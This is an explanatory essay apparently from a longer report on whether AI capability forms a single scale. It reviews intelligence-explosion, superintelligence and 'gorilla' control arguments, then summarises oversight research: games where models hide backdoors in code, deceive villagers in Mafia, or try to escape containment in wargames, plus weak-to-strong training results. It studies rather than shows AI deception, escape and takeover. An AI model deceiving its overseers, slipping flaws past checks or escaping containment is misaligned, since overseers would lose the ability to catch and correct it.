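It is less clear whether abilities are becoming more equal. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software. If both doubled every four months, the 40- to 100-fold gap between them would stay the same. That gap is five to seven doublings, so computer use would reach any given length about two years after software did. Self-driving horizons were doubling only 0.6 times a year, so their gap with software would grow about fivefold each year.

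Software benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, implied by benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam found that the gap was growing. Some of the gap arises because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them, which a company's own projects often lack.

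The way researchers build benchmarks makes it hard to tell whether AI systems are becoming more or less uneven. Researchers look for questions that current models fail, and developers then improve their models on those questions, so each benchmark appears to show a weakness disappearing. Researchers then replace the benchmark with a new one that models fail, which appears to show that unevenness persists. Both patterns would occur even if unevenness were constant. To measure the trend, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same broad set of tests, with human scores on every test and enough hard questions that no model gets close to the maximum score.

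On present evidence, people lead AI systems on fewer abilities than before, but the differences among the systems' own abilities have not clearly shrunk. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. Toner describes a similar view, that once AI can do AI research, it will find and fix its remaining weaknesses. She thinks this might be right in the long run, but that the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal in the meantime.

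Automated research would probably first close the gaps that are easy to measure. To fix a weakness, a researcher needs a test that reveals it and shows whether a change has helped. Designing such tests is one of the tasks at which METR found models lacking, so AI may be slowest to improve where it is hardest to tell good work from bad.

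## Which arguments about AI need a single scale, and do they survive without one?

Four influential arguments about advanced AI treat intelligence as something an agent has more or less of. Their conclusions are that a clever enough machine will design still cleverer ones, that AI will pass human level on its way to superintelligence, that it will do so quickly, and that machines will then control people as people control gorillas. In each argument, "more intelligent" could mean better at everything, higher on a number that predicts most scores, or having more of a capacity that underlies all performance. But an argument that uses the phrase may depend on only a few specific abilities, in which case it doesn't need a single scale.

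### Machines that design better machines

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
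3. It will therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine will design a better one still.
4. So there will be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition requires the machine to be better than people at everything, so it doesn't depend on how abilities are weighted. But his argument uses only one ability, designing AI. A machine that was better than people at that and worse at everything else could also start the process. Good knew that abilities were uneven, since he gave machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

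In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) first gives a version of his argument for superintelligence that assumes a single scale. It defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, which makes sense only if one can measure distances between minds. He then rebuilds the argument from two specific capacities. The first is one that improves itself, such as programming, since better programmers can create systems that program better still. The second is one people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, that rises when the first rises far enough.

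Suppose the first such system is 1.1 times as good at programming as its makers, and every gain in a maker's programming ability brings at least a proportional gain in the programming ability of the best system that maker can create. After n generations, programming ability will be at least 1.1ⁿ times that of the original makers, so a hundredfold gain takes at most 49 generations. If a hundredfold gain in scientific reasoning requires a thousandfold gain in programming, the gain in scientific reasoning takes at most 73 generations.

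Chalmers calls the assumption of proportional gains the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. If a 10 percent gain led to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* objects at this point that the argument's assumptions about growth lack support. This objection would apply even if every mind could be ranked perfectly.

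Claims about growth also need more than a ranking. Chalmers points out that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will fail on a rescaled version of that measure. An ability that goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 grows tenfold each time, but its logarithm goes from 1 to 2 to 3, so the proportional gains shrink. Someone who predicts an explosion therefore has to name a measure with meaningful units, such as the time needed to finish a given piece of research.

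Unevenness creates a further problem, because designing AI takes several abilities. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. METR's finding that models could not design useful tests suggests that such bottlenecks exist. People can supply the missing abilities, so an uneven system can start the process, but the parts people do will go at human speed.

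Programming ability might also explode without other abilities rising with it, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. He replies that the abilities need to rise together only in some type of system that designers can build, not in every possible mind. He adds that they need not rise in the same system, because a better designer could build a separate system for each purpose. This second reply is useful if the positive manifold among AI models exists only because developers work on many abilities at once. Gains in programming would then not spread to other abilities by themselves, but a better AI developer could still train those abilities one by one if it could measure them.

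### Passing through human level

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a path that AI might take. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he argues roughly as follows:

1. The best AI systems are far below people on any reasonable measure of general intellectual ability. (This was in 2014.)
2. Their capabilities will keep growing.
3. They will therefore match an individual person at some point, later match all of humanity combined, and eventually far exceed it.

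This path needs a single score that rises past the human value. The table shows what happens when there is no agreed single score. In it, a person scores 5 on each of two abilities, and a machine improves over four stages.

| Machine's profile | Weight on the first ability that makes the machine equal to the person |
|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 80% |
| (8, 2) | 50% |
| (12, 4) | 12.5% |
| (14, 6) | None: the machine is ahead whatever the weights |

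Almost everyone would place the machine below the person in the first row, and nobody could deny that it is above the person in the last row. Between those rows, when the machine reaches "human level" depends on the weights. Bostrom's starting point and destination can therefore both be correct even though the milestone between them has no definite date.

The philosopher Susan Schneider concludes from this, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, that AI may never go through a stage at which it performs like an ordinary person, because it may be far ahead on some abilities before it catches up on others. Anyone who waits for a humanlike system as a warning that superintelligence is near may therefore get no warning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further. In their view, intelligence has no well-defined summit, so it has no equivalent of the three-quarter mark that every climber must pass on the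 way up a mountain, whatever the route.

The concept of superintelligence survives without a single scale because Bostrom defines it differently from the path to it. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". That is close to being ahead in every domain, so the definition doesn't require weighting the domains against each other or assuming that performance in all of them has a common cause. It leaves open how many exceptions "virtually all" allows and whose interests decide which domains count.

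### From mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, redrew the scale of intelligence in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). People usually imagine a line with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky put a mouse and a chimpanzee near the left end, with the village idiot and Einstein almost touching a little further along, and let the line continue far to the right. The diagram supports this argument:

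1. Mice, chimpanzees, people and machines lie on one line that extends far beyond people.
2. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the whole human range is a tiny part of the line.
3. AI moves along the line without slowing down for people.
4. So AI will go from below the least intelligent person to above the most intelligent one very quickly.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 AGI Friday newsletter, warns that AI might jump from below the human range to above it before anyone knows what has happened.

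Of the four arguments, this one depends most on a single scale, because it requires distances as well as an order. Yudkowsky measures distance by differences in brain design, and points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But mice have a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. A small change in design can also make a large difference to performance. Bostrom himself credits "relatively minor changes" in the brain with our ancestors' great leap in ability. If he is right, differences in design are a poor guide to differences in capability. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Without a unit of measurement, neither he nor Yudkowsky could show that the other was wrong.

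The argument also implies that machines should reach a chimpanzee's abilities before a person's, but they haven't. The AI systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled were strong in language, which chimpanzees largely lack. They were weak at object permanence, whereas chimpanzees track hidden rewards as well as young children do. These systems passed people on some abilities before they caught up with chimpanzees on others, so they were never at the chimpanzee's point on the line.

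One part of the argument, that people need not be near the limit of what is possible, does hold for individual abilities. Yudkowsky's example is that people have to concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit. Computers have shown that people are not near the limit in arithmetic and chess, but for other abilities the limit could be close or far away. How quickly AI goes from novice to expert also has to be measured separately for each ability.

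### Why people decide what happens to gorillas

The most influential of the four arguments is an analogy. In Bostrom's version, it goes like this:

1. People are physically weaker than gorillas but have more general intelligence.
2. Because of that advantage, the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.
3. Machines may come to exceed people in general intelligence.
4. The fate of people would then depend on the machines.

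The gorilla argument requires that people lead on the abilities that give one species power over another, and that machines could come to lead on those same abilities. It does not require people to be ahead on everything. Some apes may be better than people at something, but as AGI Friday puts it, at some point that "stops mattering". People can clear forests and build zoos, and gorillas cannot prevent it.

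Calling humans "smarter" doesn't make clear which abilities led to their dominance. Bostrom describes the human advantage in general intelligence as modest. He attributes human dominance to the language, technology and complex social organisation that grew out of it, with each generation building on the last. That fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis, in which people's distinctive strength is learning from one another.

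Bostrom's own figures show how much human power depends on what people have accumulated. Around 5000 BC, the world's productive capacity took about two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. Today, the same growth takes ninety minutes, more than a million times as fast. Human brains can hardly have changed in 7,000 years, so the difference must come from knowledge, tools, organisation and the number of people. A person alone in a forest without these would have little control over gorillas.

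The relevant comparison is therefore between human society and AI systems, each with its own tools, resources and organisation. This weakens any argument from test scores alone, because a model that outscores people on most benchmarks does not automatically control factories or armies. But it does not make AI safe, because language models learn from human writing and so start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate.

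The analogy also leaves out an advantage that Bostrom points to. People get to build the machines, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would want. Whether developers can use this advantage depends on how well they can shape and check a system's goals, and the gorillas' experience provides no evidence about that.

Control might not require broad ability. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, scores hypothetical agents from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to measure each agent's power.

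| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

If all three agents took the same effort to build, the specialist would be the most powerful, even though a weakness in any area lowers the whole product. The post concludes that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area. The numbers are invented and the result assumes equal effort, so this shows only that such a system is possible. A commenter objected that a narrow system can try only one approach, which has to work, while a general one can search through many. Another answered that a person can supply what a narrow system lacks. For example, an AI that is only good at designing viruses would be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to use those viruses.

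The fear of losing control of AI can still be reasonable without a single scale. It would apply to more systems, because a system could be dangerous without being more capable than people overall.

### The critics' best case

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list them or decide how much each should count. People do badly in most of them. They cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. On this view, treating human performance on human tasks as the standard of general intelligence favours what one species happens to be good at.

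They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. If intelligence were a single scale, an image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle would look hopeless, since no person would make that mistake. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this proves they lack intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score does not show that an AI system has the broad abilities the score would suggest in a person. Their criticism therefore applies both to people who dismiss AI and to those who exaggerate its abilities.

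Kevin Kelly starts from similar observations and makes bolder claims. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. He says squirrels outdo people by remembering the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. The case of Ayumu is a reason to see how people do with practice before accepting that comparison. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and predicts that no single AI will do everything people do better than people can.

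Kelly's best argument for that prediction is that design involves trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many things, but none as well as a specialised tool. In 200 years of industry, machines have surpassed people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects AI to branch into many kinds of mind, more like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period than a nuclear explosion. He also doubts that thinking alone can solve most problems, because scientists need experiments, and a cleverer researcher can't make cells or particle colliders work faster.

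### Lamp posts and centre fielders

Kelly makes a claim about meaning and a forecast, and the claim about meaning is wrong. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explains why with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so they are all better players than he is, however much throwing counts relative to hitting.

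Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) make the same point as a joke in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a mock paper dated 1 April that "proves" machines can never be larger than people. Largeness could mean height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They argue that because there are infinitely many possible measures, any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts already exceed people "in narrow dimensions". A container ship is larger than a person on any measure anyone would use, so we can call it larger without choosing one.

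The parody shows that "nothing could be greater" does not follow from "there is no agreed measure", but it is not evidence that AI will surpass people at everything. Measures of size are closely linked, because an object that gets longer without changing shape also gets heavier. Abilities are linked more loosely, and AI systems can be far ahead of people in mathematics but still behind them in reading pictures.

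Kelly's trade-offs do not settle the forecast either, because a general machine only has to beat people, even if it can never beat every specialised machine. Human brains are limited because they have to fit in a skull and run on the energy in food. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human thought need not limit artificial minds. A developer could also connect many specialists, though this may be harder than it sounds. In the post's example with three kinds of intelligence, combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) would ideally give (100, 100, 5), but a clumsy combination might reach only (21, 21, 5) and be less powerful than either specialist.

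Some of Kelly's evidence is also out of date. He wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence, however one measured it. METR has since found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. This is growth in one group of abilities rather than in intelligence as a whole, but Chalmers's version of the explosion requires only growth of this kind. The comparison with industrial machines is also weaker now. Few customers wanted one industrial machine that could do unrelated jobs, but AI companies sell their models as able to do many kinds of work.

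### Realists and pluralists

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what intelligence is. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two positions with a range of views between them. Realists believe that intelligence is a single computational process, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank agents by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many different capacities, each tied to its agent's body and surroundings, and that comparing the intelligence of very different agents is impossible or meaningless.

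The best-known realist definition, by Legg and Hutter, makes intelligence a weighted sum of an agent's performance across all environments:

intelligence = Σ (weight of environment × expected performance in it).

This gives any two agents a definite order, but only by fixing the weights, so it does not answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

Desert ants illustrate the disagreement between realists and pluralists. An ant finds its way home over featureless ground by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. The same method would work badly in a forest, where there are many landmarks and obstacles get in the way. A realist says that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, finding a path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the researcher who describes it.

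Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with strict pluralism. If any strategy that helps an animal survive counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes one from another. They suggest looking instead at other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to others.

They also argue that the two positions lead to "categorically different" assessments of AI risk, with realists fearing superintelligence and pluralists focusing on harms in particular settings. Researchers on each side may tend to work on those risks, but the split doesn't follow from their beliefs. A pluralist can fear a system that is good at breaking into computers and deceiving people, whether or not those abilities have a common source. AGI Friday notes that Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who both take AI risk seriously, prefer to discuss specific capabilities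 instead of "artificial general intelligence", a common name for AI that matches people in every area.

### How often would the weaker agent still lead somewhere?

Whether machines will become ahead on everything depends on how large their average lead is compared with how much it varies. Suppose the stronger agent's lead averages d and varies across abilities with a standard deviation of s, following a bell curve. Write Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. The stronger agent then leads on any one ability with probability Φ(d/s). If the leads on n abilities are independent, it leads on all of them with probability Φ(d/s)ⁿ, so the weaker agent stays ahead somewhere with probability

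1 - Φ(d/s)ⁿ.

| Average lead | 1 ability | 10 abilities | 50 abilities | 500 abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = s | 16% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| d = 2s | 2.3% | 21% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| d = 3s | 0.13% | 1.3% | 6.5% | 49% |
| d = 4s | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths for as long as their minds work differently from machines, and Bostrom's definition requires machines to outperform people in virtually all domains. The row for d = 2s shows that people could keep some strengths even if machines met that definition. With 50 abilities, the weaker agent would probably still lead on at least one, but the stronger agent would lead on about 49.

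A weaker agent is also much more likely to lead on some ability than on one that matters. At d = 2s, it has a 68 percent chance of leading on at least one of 50 abilities, but only a 2.3 percent chance of leading on any particular one. If an overseer needs to lead on at least one of five particular abilities, the chance is 11 percent. If it needs to lead on three particular abilities at once, the chance is about one in 85,000. A stronger agent may also avoid contests that it would lose. In a discussion with AGI Friday, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran compares this to people turning on the lights in a dark room instead of relying on their poor night vision. But he doubts that a system attempting something very big could avoid all its weaknesses, and he expects any AI catastrophe to look weirder than the usual stories, in which the machine solves every problem smoothly.

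The model overstates the weaker agent's chances if the leads are not independent. If the 50 abilities fell into ten groups whose members always had the same lead, there would be only ten chances to be ahead, and the 68 percent would drop to 21 percent. For the same reason, critics cannot make it more likely that humans are better at something just by dividing abilities more finely. Leads in memory for kitchens and memory for gardens, for example, would hardly be independent.

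Correlated test scores also make the stronger agent's lead more even across abilities. Suppose agents come from one population in which each ability has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of abilities correlates at r. A share r of the variance in each score is then common to all abilities, and the rest is specific to that ability. Only the specific parts make the lead vary from one ability to another, so the lead's standard deviation is s = √(2(1 - r)). With an average lead of 2 and 50 abilities, the weaker agent's chance of being ahead on at least one is 93 percent if r is 0.25, 37 percent if r is 0.64 (the average Kearns found among language models), and 0.7 percent if r is 0.85.

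A person and a model do not belong to one such population, so researchers have to measure s for them directly. If the overseer is an average person, d is the system's average z value across tasks and s is its jaggedness index. With an index of 1.5, d would reach 4s when the system's average lead was 6 human standard deviations. The overseer would then almost certainly lead on none of 50 independent abilities.

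The critics' forecast depends on whether unevenness grows in proportion to the average lead. If the lead grows while unevenness stays the same, machines will eventually be ahead on practically everything. If both grow in proportion, the ratio of lead to unevenness, d/s, stays constant and people keep the same chance of leading somewhere. METR's 2025 figures, in which self-driving fell further behind software every year, show that some gaps widen. The bell curve may also be wrong for abilities that depend on something a system lacks entirely, such as a body, and people could stay ahead on those even if the average lead were enormous.

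### Which arguments remain

The table gives the weakest assumption about capability that each argument can work with.

| Argument | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will cross the human range quickly because that range is narrow | Measurable distances on one line | Falls |
| AI will reach human level at a definite point | An agreed weighting of abilities | Falls |
| "Smarter than humans" is meaningless | No agent can be ahead on everything | Falls |
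| AI will surpass people in virtually all domains | A large average lead compared with its variation | Possible, but a forecast to be tested |
| Machines will design ever better machines | A lead in AI design, with returns that do not shrink too fast | Survives if restated |
| Machines could control people as people control gorillas | A lead in the abilities and resources that give control | Survives if restated |

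Restating the arguments in terms of specific abilities makes them easier to test. It is hard to know what would count as evidence that a machine has more general intelligence than humanity, but much easier to find out whether a system can do AI research without help, gain unauthorized access to computers, or persuade people to act against their interests. The restated arguments are also narrower, because evidence about one ability supports few conclusions about the others unless they have been shown to rise together.

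Some arguments about AI do not depend on a single scale of capability. Developers may give a system goals they did not intend, whatever its capability profile. Criminals may misuse a system that is good at one dangerous task. Competition may lead companies to release systems before they understand them. Good's paper also contains an argument of this kind. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition people often leave out when they quote him. Docility concerns how a machine behaves, and its rank in intelligence cannot guarantee it.

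The claim that a weaker overseer cannot check a stronger system also needs restating in terms of the abilities that checking requires. But researchers calculating an overseer's chances of success have mostly given each side a single number for capability. That simplification is reasonable only if the abilities needed for checking rise and fall with other abilities.

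## What do models of oversight that use one capability number predict?

These models of oversight predict that an overseer is usually less likely to succeed as the capability gap between it and the system it oversees grows, but the size of the drop varies greatly between tasks. The most detailed calculation is in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). Scalable oversight means methods that aim to let overseers judge systems more capable than themselves. Engels and colleagues give each AI model one score for general capability and use it to estimate how well the model would do in an oversight task, either as the overseer or as the system being overseen.

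### From a general score to a chance of winning

The calculation has four steps:

1. The overseer and the system play a game that one of them must win. For example, the system tries to hide a flaw in a program and the overseer tries to spot it.
2. Each AI model has a general Elo score. An Elo score is a rating that gives the chance of one player beating another. The general scores come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.
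3. A curve converts general Elo into skill at the game, which is also an Elo score. The curve starts flat, because models below some level cannot play at all. It then rises in a straight line, and becomes flat again once nobody could play any better. Overseers and systems have separate curves.
4. The overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)), where the gap is the system's game score minus the overseer's.

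If the two game scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher scorer's odds of winning by ten, a convention borrowed from chess.

Suppose the system is 400 points ahead in general Elo. If game skill rises one for one with general skill, the game gap is also 400 and the overseer wins 9 percent of games. If game skill rises only a quarter as fast, the game gap is 100 and the overseer wins 36 percent. If the overseer also starts 200 points up, perhaps because the rules favour it, the overseer leads by 100 and wins 64 percent. The general gap is 400 in all three cases, so it is not enough to predict which side is more likely to win.

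On the flat top of the curve, extra capability makes no difference. Engels and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which two players take turns counting upwards from 1. On each turn a player says the next one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play the game. The weakest models often broke the rules, stronger ones played better, and the strongest reliably used the winning strategy. An overseer who moved first and knew the strategy would beat a system of any capability. Real oversight tasks are unlikely to have such a simple perfect strategy, but on some the system's advantage may level off.

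### Four games with different slopes

Engels and colleagues then had 14 language models play both roles in four games that resemble oversight more closely. The abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (NeurIPS 2025) gives the predicted success rates for overseeing a system 400 general Elo points above the overseer.

| Game | The overseer's job | As general Elo rises | Success at a gap of 400 |
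|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly the killer | Overseers improve faster than systems | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Systems improve faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company | Overseers improve faster than systems | 9.4% |

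These slopes matter even if the system always stays the same distance ahead in general capability. Suppose each general point adds one point to an overseer's game score but only half a point to a system's, and that both would have the same game score at the overseer's starting general score. If the system stays 400 general points ahead, the overseer wins 24 percent of games at first, 50 percent after both sides gain 400 general points, and 76 percent after they gain another 400.

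In backdoor code the trend goes the other way. Overseers start well ahead, but systems gain more from each point of capability and would eventually overtake them if both lines stayed straight. The systems' line may flatten, however. More capable models more often produced a flaw that worked, but overseers were just as likely to catch a working flaw when a more capable model had written it. The systems' rising score therefore seems to reflect programming skill more than skill at deception, and this source of improvement would run out once models almost always produced a working flaw.

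### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table are for chains of oversight. In a chain, an overseer checks a slightly stronger system, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the chances of success at each step. For each game, they report the success rate for the best number of steps.

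Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail. If both sides' game skill rises one for one with general Elo, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 / (1 + 10^((D/n - a)/400)))^n,

where D is the general gap between the first overseer and the target. The overseer's head start, a, is its lead at the game over a system with the same general Elo. With D = 800, the results are:

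| Overseer's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Chaining lowers the chance of success for an overseer with no head start, but nearly quadruples it for one with a head start of 400 points. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when neither side has a head start and the slopes are equal, and their simulations suggest the same when the system has the head start. If the overseer's head start is very large, the best steps are about 174 points each, so about nine steps are best for a general capability gap of 1,500 points.

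Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. A random player would almost never win the other games, so a 13.5 percent success rate in Mafia may take more skill than 51.7 percent in debate. The team's summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls to nearly zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In debate, however, the rate levels off at about 50 percent.

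Engels and colleagues compare these rates with the standards for other dangerous technologies. The United States requires civilian aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. An overseer would need to be 2,000 points ahead at the game to lose only once in 100,000 plays. The risk also grows as oversight is repeated. If each round has an independent 1 percent chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 rounds, which is less than six years at one round a month.

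### How reliable are the percentages?

The models in the experiments had general scores from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. With the largest gap, 274 points, voters would prefer the top model's answer to the bottom model's about 83 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues got the figures for a 400-point gap by extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither systems nor overseers level off. The overseer would do better than predicted if systems levelled off first, and worse if overseers did.

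The researchers tested only single steps and multiplied the results to estimate how often a whole chain would succeed. This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose two steps each succeed 76 percent of the time. The chain succeeds 58 percent of the time if the steps are independent, 76 percent if they always fail in the same cases, and 52 percent if they never fail in the same cases.

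The games are also simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive their overseers, but a system that had learned to deceive through training might be better at it. In the wargames, a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated events and decided who had won, so the results depend partly on its judgments of what was plausible. Chatbot Arena scores measure people's preferences between answers, which are only a rough guide to capability. The strongest model in the experiments was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, so the curves may look different for current systems.

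For these reasons, the individual percentages are much less certain than the finding that the games differ. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) leaves out that finding when it summarises the work as showing that oversight success falls as the capability gap grows. The summary is generally true, but someone planning to oversee a particular system also needs to know the slopes and starting points for the task, which can matter more than the size of the gap.

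Even separate curves for overseers and systems may be too simple, because general capability may not predict skill at the game. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied a smaller version of Mafia. A detective knows who the mafioso is and tries to convince a villager, while the mafioso tries to mislead the villager. The formula they propose has three separate abilities:

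log odds that the mafioso wins = v × (m - d).

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective is one point better than the mafioso, the mafioso wins 27 percent of games against a villager with v = 1 and 12 percent against one with v = 2. If the mafioso is one point better, the mafioso wins 73 and 88 percent, respectively. A more responsive villager is therefore a better overseer only when the detective is more skilled than the mafioso.

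Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to 14,000 games between ten models and found no consistent advantage for larger ones. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, was right 85.7 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading models at the time, was right 50.6 percent of the time, which is about chance and worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 Mini, another small model, was the best at disclosing. Engels and colleagues had found that skill at Mafia rose fairly steadily with general Elo, so Costa and Vicente's simpler rules or different set of models may explain why their result differed. They also tested only 140 of the 1,000 possible ways to assign the ten models to the three roles. Still, their results are a reason not to choose an overseer by its general score.

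### Weak teachers and strong students

An older approach measures the gap by model size, and asks how much of a strong model's ability a weaker model can bring out by training it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples, mistakes included, and then trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

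(student's score - teacher's score) / (student's best score - teacher's score).

The student's best score is the score it gets after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent, and the student's best score is 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher's score and its own best score.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended on the task.

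| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student and the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Share falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Little change |

A bigger gap therefore hurt in chess and helped with language questions. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which a small model trained a medium one, which then trained a larger one. The chain clearly helped in chess, where large gaps were the problem, but it made little difference to language questions and none to predicting preferences. These experiments tested training rather than catching a dishonest system, but they show that a chain may not help even when each step is small.

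The training method mattered as much as the capability gap between teacher and student. When Burns and colleagues trained students to favor their own confident answers over the teacher's labels, the share of the performance gap recovered on language questions rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest teacher and the largest student. They warned that future systems may be harder to teach this way, because their students had learned from text written by people who could already do the tasks, and no such text will exist for abilities beyond human level.

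Later theory helps explain why the gap alone is a poor predictor. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for the hard ones. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits are the teacher's quality and what the training rewards. The amount of training also matters, because a student trained on unlimited labels would eventually copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw students with much weaker teachers improve at first and then get worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

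AI agents have since found much better training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a teacher of about half a billion parameters supervised a student of about four billion. Two human researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods, and the best recovered 23 percent of the gap at judging chatbot answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97 percent. The teacher and student stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the method.

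But results varied by task. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the second method relied on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker for code. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

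The 97 percent also depended on correct answers that a real overseer would not have when people cannot judge the work. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and get each one scored against those answers, which makes it easier to find a method that suits one particular test.

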